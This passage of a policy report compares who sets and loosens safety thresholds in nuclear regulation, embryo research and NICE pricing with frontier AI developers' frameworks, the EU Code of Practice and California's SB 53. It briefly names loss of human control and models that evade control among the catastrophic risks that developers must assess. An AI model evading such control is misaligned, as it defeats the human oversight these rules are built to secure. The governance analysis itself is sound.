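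In March 2026, however, the NRC issued a new licensing framework for advanced reactors. Applicants who use it propose their own risk measures and objectives (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026), but the measures must be acceptable to the NRC (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The agency received 158 comments on its draft and changed a proposal about health objectives, among other things, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

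In July 2026 the NRC also proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The proposal followed an executive order that criticised the scientific model behind American radiation limits, but the agency kept the model, as Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in UCS's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that workers and the public could receive more radiation just to save the industry money. The public had until 31 August to comment, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for February 2027.

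### Tolerable risk in British industry

Britain's risk limits grew out of a long public inquiry into plans for Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, the barrister who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

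Until then, people had tended to leave such questions to experts, some of whom thought that public discussion only provoked objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE disagreed, and in 1988 it published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which explained the risks to a general audience. HSE invited comments and published all of them. Another public inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

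The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE's framework treats an individual's annual risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000.

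These figures match dangers people already knew. The most exposed groups of workers, in industries such as mining, faced a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Traffic killed over 5,000 people a year in a population of about 57 million, or roughly 1 in 11,000. Gas fires and explosions at home killed about 1 in a million. HSE noted that people accept much less risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it, which helps explain why the limit for the public is stricter than the one for workers.

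Between the upper and lower limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This typically means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant, each with a 5 in 100,000 yearly chance of being killed by it, and that a new valve would halve the risk. Over forty years, the valve would save one life on average (1,000 × 2.5 in 100,000 × 40). The company should probably install the valve if it costs £1 million, but would not have to if it costs £500 million. A simple threshold, by contrast, gives a company just below it no reason to reduce the risk further. The principle is flexible but vague, and Koessler and colleagues report complaints that it stifles innovation.

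The Health and Safety Commission, whose members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, oversaw policy, while HSE's inspectors licensed nuclear sites. The law barred the commission from telling the inspectors what to do in a particular case, so employers and unions could influence how much risk was tolerable in general but could not get one plant approved or closed.

The process was slow. Layfield's inquiry closed in March 1985, and in a debate recorded in Hansard (1987), one MP complained that its report of over 3,000 pages did not cover the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. But the framework has lasted. HSE later extended it to other industries, and tolerability is still central to the decisions of ONR, Britain's present nuclear regulator.

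### The fourteen-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The technique gave scientists human embryos outside the body, and no law governed how they could use them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, a social worker, a professor of theology and one developmental biologist, Anne McLaren. The committee took evidence from medical, scientific and religious organisations and from members of the public.

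The committee could not calculate an answer, because its members disagreed about the moral status of an embryo and no experiment could settle that. But they could tie a limit to one of several stages in an embryo's development. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Others preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has attached itself to the womb. An American ethics board had proposed 14 days in 1979, and the British Medical Association favoured the same limit. Warnock's committee also chose 14 days. At about that point a structure called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee saw this as the beginning of an individual's development. Anyone could also check a limit set in days.

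Three committee members opposed all research on embryos, and four others objected to creating embryos specially for research. The committee published their dissents alongside its recommendations in 1984.

Parliament nearly banned embryo research in 1985, when a bill to do so passed an early vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66 and failed only because it ran out of time. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college set up a voluntary licensing authority, with lay members, which applied the fourteen-day limit before any law required it. In 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond fourteen days and created a regulator to license research. The regulator's chair must come from outside medicine and embryo research.

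For its first quarter of a century, the limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion before any country allowed them. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023, and the British regulator has since supported the same limit.

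Supporters of extending the 14-day limit on embryo research want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin. Opponents reply that if Parliament changes the limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the public will have little reason to trust the next one. Both sides have a point, because the science has changed, but the limit was always partly a promise to people who disliked the research. Only Parliament can change it, so the scientists who would benefit have to persuade elected politicians in public.

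### The price of a year of healthy life

Medicines raise a different question, because money spent on one patient might have helped another more. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which the government set up in 1999, advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. If a new drug costs £16,000 more than the existing treatment and adds one year of life at half of full health, the extra cost is £32,000 per QALY.

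For most of its history, NICE usually accepted treatments below £20,000 per QALY and wanted special reasons above £30,000. These figures emerged from NICE's early decisions, not from a parliament or public panel, and its leaders acknowledged that there was little empirical basis for them. Economists led by Karl Claxton at the University of York later estimated that the NHS produces a QALY for about £13,000 at the margin. If that estimate is right, other patients lose more than two QALYs for each one the NHS buys at £30,000.

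NICE did ask the public about the values behind its decisions. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of thirty people who together resembled the adult population. They met for a few days at a time, heard from experts, and discussed questions such as whether a patient's age should count. Members generally opposed valuing a year of life more at one age than at another. In 2008 NICE asked them when it should approve treatments that cost more than its usual range, but did not ask them to choose the range itself.

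The council's advice did not bind NICE. In 2006 a majority of members supported a "rule of rescue", under which the NHS would spend more to save people in immediate danger of death. NICE declined to adopt it as a separate rule, arguing that other patients would lose care. It published this reasoning, so people could at least see why it had rejected the advice. But the council existed at NICE's discretion, and NICE stopped convening it in the mid-2010s. A later programme, NICE Listens, brings together a new group for each topic.

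NICE has relaxed its threshold several times. From 2009 it allowed higher prices for drugs that extended life near its end, after an outcry over cancer drugs, and in 2022 it replaced that exception with extra weight for severe diseases. The largest general change came from the British government, which announced in December 2025, as part of a deal with the United States on drug prices and tariffs, that the normal range would rise to £25,000–£35,000. The drug in the example, at £32,000, would go from above the range to inside it without becoming more effective. Voters can hold ministers to account for that choice, but ministers made it under pressure from a trading partner and an industry that wanted higher prices.

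### Outside boards created by technology companies

A technology company can also invite outsiders to check its decisions without waiting for a government. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, with $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022, so it cannot simply cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. The company chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it select the other members.

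When Meta's Oversight Board rules on a particular post or account, Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but criticised the company for making it indefinite, and Facebook then set a term of two years. But in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without referring the changes to the board, which later criticised them as hasty.

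A safety threshold is closer to a general policy than to a ruling on one post. A developer that copied Meta's design exactly would let outsiders decide small matters but only advise on the threshold. The trust is still worth copying, and so is the binding power if the board could use it to block a model before release.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. One of the other members withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Because Google had picked the members itself, objections to a member were also objections to Google, and it could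 dissolve the council whenever it liked. A council that someone else had appointed for a fixed term might have survived the same dispute.

### How far the comparison holds

Like AI developers now, nuclear regulators in 1986 had few accidents to learn from, but they could estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no such records, and many of the dangers of AI involve people who intend harm. The nuclear goals give little help with those dangers, because in 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material after finding no basis for measuring the risk. Many capability thresholds cover the misuse of models for weapons and cyberattacks, which presents the same measurement problem.

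The numbers do not transfer well either. If the United States applied the nuclear limit for prompt deaths, 5 in 10 million a year, to AI and to its whole population of about 340 million, it would permit an average of 170 deaths a year. A model that created a 1 in 6,000 yearly chance of an attack killing a million people would just meet this limit. The trial goals of 1980 would have been stricter, because they raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2 to give more weight to large disasters. An attack that killed a million people would then count as almost 16 million deaths, and the permitted chance would fall to about 1 in 93,000. The NRC left this weighting out of its final policy. For AI, where the worst cases are much larger than a reactor accident, how to weigh them would matter more than the choice between 0.1% and 1%.

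Both processes would also be too slow for frontier AI. The NRC took seven years to get from the first recommendation to a final policy, and Britain took eight to get from Warnock's appointment to an Act of Parliament. In the meantime, though, American plants still had to meet the older engineering requirements, and British embryo researchers accepted voluntary licences. The NRC's two-year trial also suggests that a temporary AI threshold could be improved by applying the proposed limit to past decisions and seeing which of them it would have changed.

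The NRC and HSE also already had staff, legal powers and access to the plants. Even the self-regulators in American finance and nuclear operation work alongside a government agency. Where AI has no such regulator, Britain's experience with embryo research shows that a legislature can create one, and that professional bodies can maintain limits for a few years until it does. Those bodies had a strong reason to behave well, since Parliament had come close to banning their work. AI developers will have a similar reason only if they think strict legislation could realistically pass.

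Some lessons apply regardless of accident data or the pace of the technology. The fourteen-day limit was easier to agree on because no laboratory had yet reached it, and developers and governments would find it easier to agree on a limit for abilities that no model has yet. Warnock's committee also shows that a group can set a workable limit without agreeing on the moral question behind it, if it publishes the dissents and leaves the final vote to elected representatives. The nuclear and industrial cases suggest separating the people who decide how much risk is tolerable from those who license each plant, while checking that the technical targets still match the original goal.

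Public control alone will not keep a threshold strict. An executive order led the NRC to propose dropping a basic principle of radiation protection, and a trade deal changed NICE's price range. A government that sets AI thresholds will face similar pressure from developers and from allies who want access to the developers' models. The NRC at least has to publish its proposal, take comments and issue a final rule before the change takes effect. An AI threshold needs a similar procedure for loosening it as well as setting it.

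## What developers' own rules say about who decides

Frontier developers have written procedures for setting and changing their safety thresholds. A few had published theirs before May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The commitments are voluntary, but they are the closest thing to a common rule on who should have a say in the thresholds.

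### The promise made in Seoul

Each company promised to set thresholds above which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. In the most extreme cases, according to a UK government press release, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should define the thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they decided.

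The term "trusted actors" lets a company choose almost anyone as an adviser. A paid consultant who spent an afternoon reading a draft could count, and so could a government agency that had tested the company's models for months. The company does not have to follow or publish the advice. The words "as appropriate" also let it decide whether to consult its government at all. People who advise on where to set a threshold do not necessarily get to check whether a model has reached it.

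The companies also promised to explain how governments, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks. However, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes a large exception. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still give more detail to trusted actors, but nobody outside the company decides whether the exception applies.

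Governments at the summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and hoped to discuss proposals from companies, civil society and academics before the next summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The French summit, in February 2025, ended without shared thresholds, which left each company to write its own.

### The path through OpenAI

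OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, contains the High and Critical thresholds and specifies who makes the decisions. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how OpenAI complies with Californian and European law and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a release. OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* but was still using its ratings in November 2026, when it gave a Critical rating to a new model for finding security flaws (reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

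Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests. For each test, they choose in advance a score, called an indicative threshold, that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the capability threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deeper study, for example by outside specialists, or find that the model has crossed the capability threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough.

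The choice of test score can therefore matter as much as the published threshold. Suppose staff set the indicative threshold at 80% on a test of laboratory skills, and a new model scores 75%. The group may investigate no further. If staff had chosen 70%, the same result would have been a warning that the model might be High. OpenAI's public definition of High would be the same in both cases, so an outsider who had helped write it would not notice the difference. However, OpenAI asks the group to weigh all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so it need not follow the scores mechanically.

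OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has its strongest role in approving threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI derives its thresholds from these models. The group only advises on releases. It sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, who makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

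Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. A member who recommends against a release may need reappointment within a year from the executive who wanted it. Nothing in the framework suggests that OpenAI has removed anyone for opposing a release, but the rules do not protect members from being removed for it.

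OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order different ones, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board's power to overrule is the only formal power in OpenAI's framework that can stop a release the chief executive wants. However, the chief executive does not need the committee's approval first, so the directors have to learn of a problem and act in time. A rule that no Critical model may leave the company until the committee has voted would be much stronger, because a release could not go ahead if the directors did nothing.

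In November 2026, OpenAI described a system that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every release the framework covers. It is unclear whether OpenAI has relaxed this requirement or was also describing smaller decisions that the requirement never covered.

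The advice also depends on the staff who prepare the reports. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee decides how much money and staff this work receives.

### How OpenAI can change its thresholds

Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same process as releases. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. For the newer framework, OpenAI lists who may propose changes: the group, the executives, and several senior managers, including the general counsel and the heads of safety systems and preparedness. The company's lawyers oversee the process and present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's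 Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring either body to approve them.

OpenAI publishes important changes to the newer framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. The public may therefore not learn for up to a month that OpenAI has loosened a threshold. Critics can then compare the two versions, but too late to influence the decision.

The threshold for harm also depends heavily on who defines it. In OpenAI's own framework, severe harm starts at thousands of casualties. The definition in the newer framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI acknowledges that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the newer one.

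Something similar happened with persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. A year later, OpenAI's framework for regulators listed "harmful manipulation" as a risk. OpenAI has set tiers for cyberattacks and weapons but not for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. An outside rule can evidently get a company to list a risk, but the company may still not have a threshold for it.

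OpenAI can also weaken its safeguards without changing a threshold. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are sensible and limit the danger that each company copies the least careful one. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and no outside body has to agree.

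In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would create an earlier point at which someone could stop a model, before the company had spent the whole training budget, so it matters whether that person can refuse approval or only comment.

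### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares these decisions with a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy is sound and that people follow it. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version with a rewritten version 3.0 in February 2026, so the provisions below come from the earlier rules.

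Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, other internal teams commented on them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, the officer had a formal share in the decision, but was still an employee. Anthropic also promised to share summaries of the reports with its regular staff and a fuller version with a smaller group, which gave more people a chance to spot mistakes but no power to block a release.

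Changes to the policy needed more people's consent than decisions about a particular model. The chief executive and the officer proposed them, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect and to record the differences in a change log. This gave outsiders some warning, but the policy did not guarantee them a minimum notice period or a chance to comment.

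The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give people with no financial stake in Anthropic some control over its board. Its trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of the directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually choose a majority. The trustees had only indirect power over thresholds, because version 2.2 required the board only to consult them and let it raise a threshold over their objections. They could try to replace directors, but that might take longer than releasing a model.

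A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. This provision matters more after a stock-market listing, because early investors who knowingly accepted the arrangement can then sell their shares to funds that would prefer faster growth. A listed company also has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, which gives outsiders more information but no say in where a safety threshold should lie.

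Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed to asking external experts for input while it developed and carried out its assessments, and said it might ask them again before making a final decision. It would also commission a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that this review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had run every required test on time, but would not have to consider whether the threshold was too high.

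### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The published rules of the other large developers identify fewer of the people who decide. Google DeepMind's framework contains "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version. The provisions that METR quotes do not specify whether a research manager, a committee or a Google executive decides that a model has reached a level.

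At Meta, research and product teams review a model's remaining risk, with specialists from other fields where needed. A "leadership team", whose members Meta does not name in these provisions, then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. The team has considerable discretion because Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Applying them requires judging whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, and the answer can change whenever a competitor releases a model.

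Microsoft gives the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Staff must send them a recommendation arguing, among other things, that the model's additional benefits outweigh any remaining risk. These executives therefore decide how much risk the public should bear for those benefits, as well as check test results. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the process, but the quoted provisions do not require the board to approve a release.

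xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relies more heavily on numerical thresholds than most other developers. It assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular risks, but the provisions in METR's comparison do not identify who chooses the numbers or who can overrule a risk owner. A numerical threshold makes it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise. It does not make the choice of number any more legitimate.

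The table shows the roles at all six companies. OpenAI's row combines its two frameworks. The other rows are based on METR's December 2025 comparison, and "not named" means the provisions quoted there do not identify a person or body. A board can normally overrule executives under company law, so the column on overruling lists only powers mentioned in a framework.

| Developer | Proposes a threshold | Approves it | Judges that a model has reached it | Can overrule | Amends the framework | Outsiders consulted | Must publish |
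|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, senior managers | Chief executive or designee | Safety Advisory Group, with the final say for the chief executive or designee | Board | Chief executive or designee, after the group's advice | Experts and evaluators, at OpenAI's choice | Test results and reasons for release; important changes to the newer framework |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named | Board, after consulting the trust | Experts on assessments; yearly reviewer of procedures | Summaries of reports; policy changes before they take effect |
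| Google DeepMind | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Unnamed governance bodies review changes | Not named | Not specified; aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta | Not named | Not named | Review teams, then a leadership team | Not named | Not named | Experts "where appropriate" | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Not named | Not named | Staff assess; executive officers or delegates decide on deployment | Board has oversight, but no stated veto | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes | Not named | Capabilities, limitations and risk rating, without hazardous details |
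| xAI | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not specified |

The blanks do not prove that nobody does these jobs, because METR selected passages from longer documents and companies also have unpublished internal rules. But an outsider who wants to hold someone responsible for a threshold needs to know who set it, and a public document that refers only to "we" or "leadership" does not help much.

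### Patterns across the frameworks

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include accountability provisions and a way to update the rules, but only nine have capability thresholds and only eight have conditions for halting development. METR defines accountability broadly enough that a company can qualify by making its own managers responsible for safety. Far fewer frameworks require anyone to explain a decision to an outsider who can impose consequences.

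Some smaller developers give their boards a larger role. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions about risks that staff have raised. Magic, an American start-up that develops coding models, requires its board to approve any increase in its thresholds, with input from external security and AI safety advisers. This is one of the few rules that specifically govern loosening a threshold. It prevents managers from making the change on their own, although the advisers cannot block it.

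Despite its name, the Frontier AI Governance Board at G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is an internal committee, not a board of directors. Its members are the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel, and the company's executive committee approves its proposals to change the framework. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive has delegated the final decision on whether a product is safe to the chief scientist. This makes it easy to see who is responsible, but gives no independent person a veto.

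Independent graders have also been unimpressed by the practices behind the frameworks. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in its AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The grades cover safety practices as a whole, from research to information sharing, so a company could improve its grade considerably by testing and publishing more, even if its chief executive still made the final decision on every threshold.

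### What outsiders are asked to do

OpenAI writes that when it decides which risks to include in its framework, it draws, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum, the US government and the European Commission. This fits the promise made in Seoul. However, a reader of the framework cannot tell what any of them recommended or whether OpenAI took the advice.

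Once its thresholds exist, OpenAI may also ask outside experts to test a model, attack its safeguards or give the Safety Advisory Group an opinion on the evidence. In December 2025 it announced plans for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as an advisory group. Such experts could improve OpenAI's judgement, for example by noticing that a test misses a common method of attack.

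Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that independent bodies should help set thresholds as well as verify that companies respect them. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the only judges of their products' safety. Their example from AI is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. They welcome the fact that Google disclosed this and began preparing safeguards, but they found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to define the threshold, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do next. They also doubt that cross-industry initiatives can provide the missing independence, because leading developers supply nearly all of those initiatives' funding.

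The most ambitious outside checks so far are on how developers apply thresholds and on their other safety claims. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. In November, the company announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise.

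Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee not on an approved list contacted its assessors, they would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees from reporting that managers had ignored a warning.

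OpenAI told the broadcaster that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Even an assessor with full access to staff and messages would need a separate power to delay a release or change the threshold OpenAI judges it against.

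## What the laws require and what they leave to developers

Governments have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models, though some provisions start only in 2027 or 2028. The United Kingdom has no such law. None of these governments has set the level of capability at which a developer must stop. The laws differ mainly in who checks the threshold the developer has chosen and in the penalty for ignoring it.

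### The European Union's Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not specify how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that has not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

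Under the Code, developers must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each risk, the developer normally defines "systemic risk tiers", which are mostly capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thought. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing or releasing the model until it has reduced the risk.

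The developer still sets the acceptable risk, decides which capability corresponds to that risk and judges whether the model has reached it. But unlike a developer with a voluntary framework, it must defend these choices to the Commission's AI Office, which receives the full framework and a report on each model. Independent external evaluators must usually test the model too. The Code waives this requirement if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

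Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses, or that breaks its duties under the Act, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official who thinks a tier is too high can use these powers, but the Act contains no figure to compare the tier with. The official would have to argue, possibly in court, that the developer's idea of an acceptable risk is wrong.

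### How the Code was drafted

Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups took part in drafting the Code. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The final version came out in July, just over nine months after the opening meeting.

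That is much faster than the seven years American officials needed for the nuclear safety goals, so wide consultation does not have to take that long. But the drafters avoided the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, by leaving it to each developer. They might have needed far longer if they had tried to agree on a number.

During consultation, the drafters also removed a harm from the list that every developer had to assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination on that list, but the third moved it to an optional one. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in protest at how little the draft did to protect access to reliable information. The final Code requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they look for further systemic risks, but lets them judge whether their model poses any.

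Other critics objected to how the Commission ran the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that the largest developers had special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and crowded online meetings. The chairs had reason to meet the developers separately, since they knew the most about the models and would have to carry out the Code. But the arrangement gave these companies more chances to make their case than the people the rules were supposed to protect.

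Several developers also objected, arguing that compulsory external testing went further than the Act required. When Meta refused to sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. Because signing was voluntary, developers had unusual influence. A civil society group that disliked the text could only criticise it or leave, but the drafters had to keep most of the handful of frontier developers willing to sign, because the Code would have been of little use if they had all stayed away.

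### California's SB 53

California's present law, SB 53, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Among other things, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible, according to FPF's legal explainer *California's SB 53*. Newsom then convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

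California's SB 53 applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. The legislature thus defined which harms count but set no limit on how probable they may be. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. A developer could satisfy this requirement with either a high or a low threshold.

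The public learns more under SB 53 than under the European Code. A large developer must publish its framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and dangerous details if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes.

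SB 53 is weakest on checking compliance. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for handling the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A salesperson or outside contractor who discovers the same problem does not get these particular protections.

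In California, a developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required report or makes a materially false statement can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. Its largest possible European fine would be $300 million. California's penalty might matter to a company that cares about its reputation or commits many violations, but it would hardly outweigh the profit from releasing an important model a few months early.

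### What California learned in the first year

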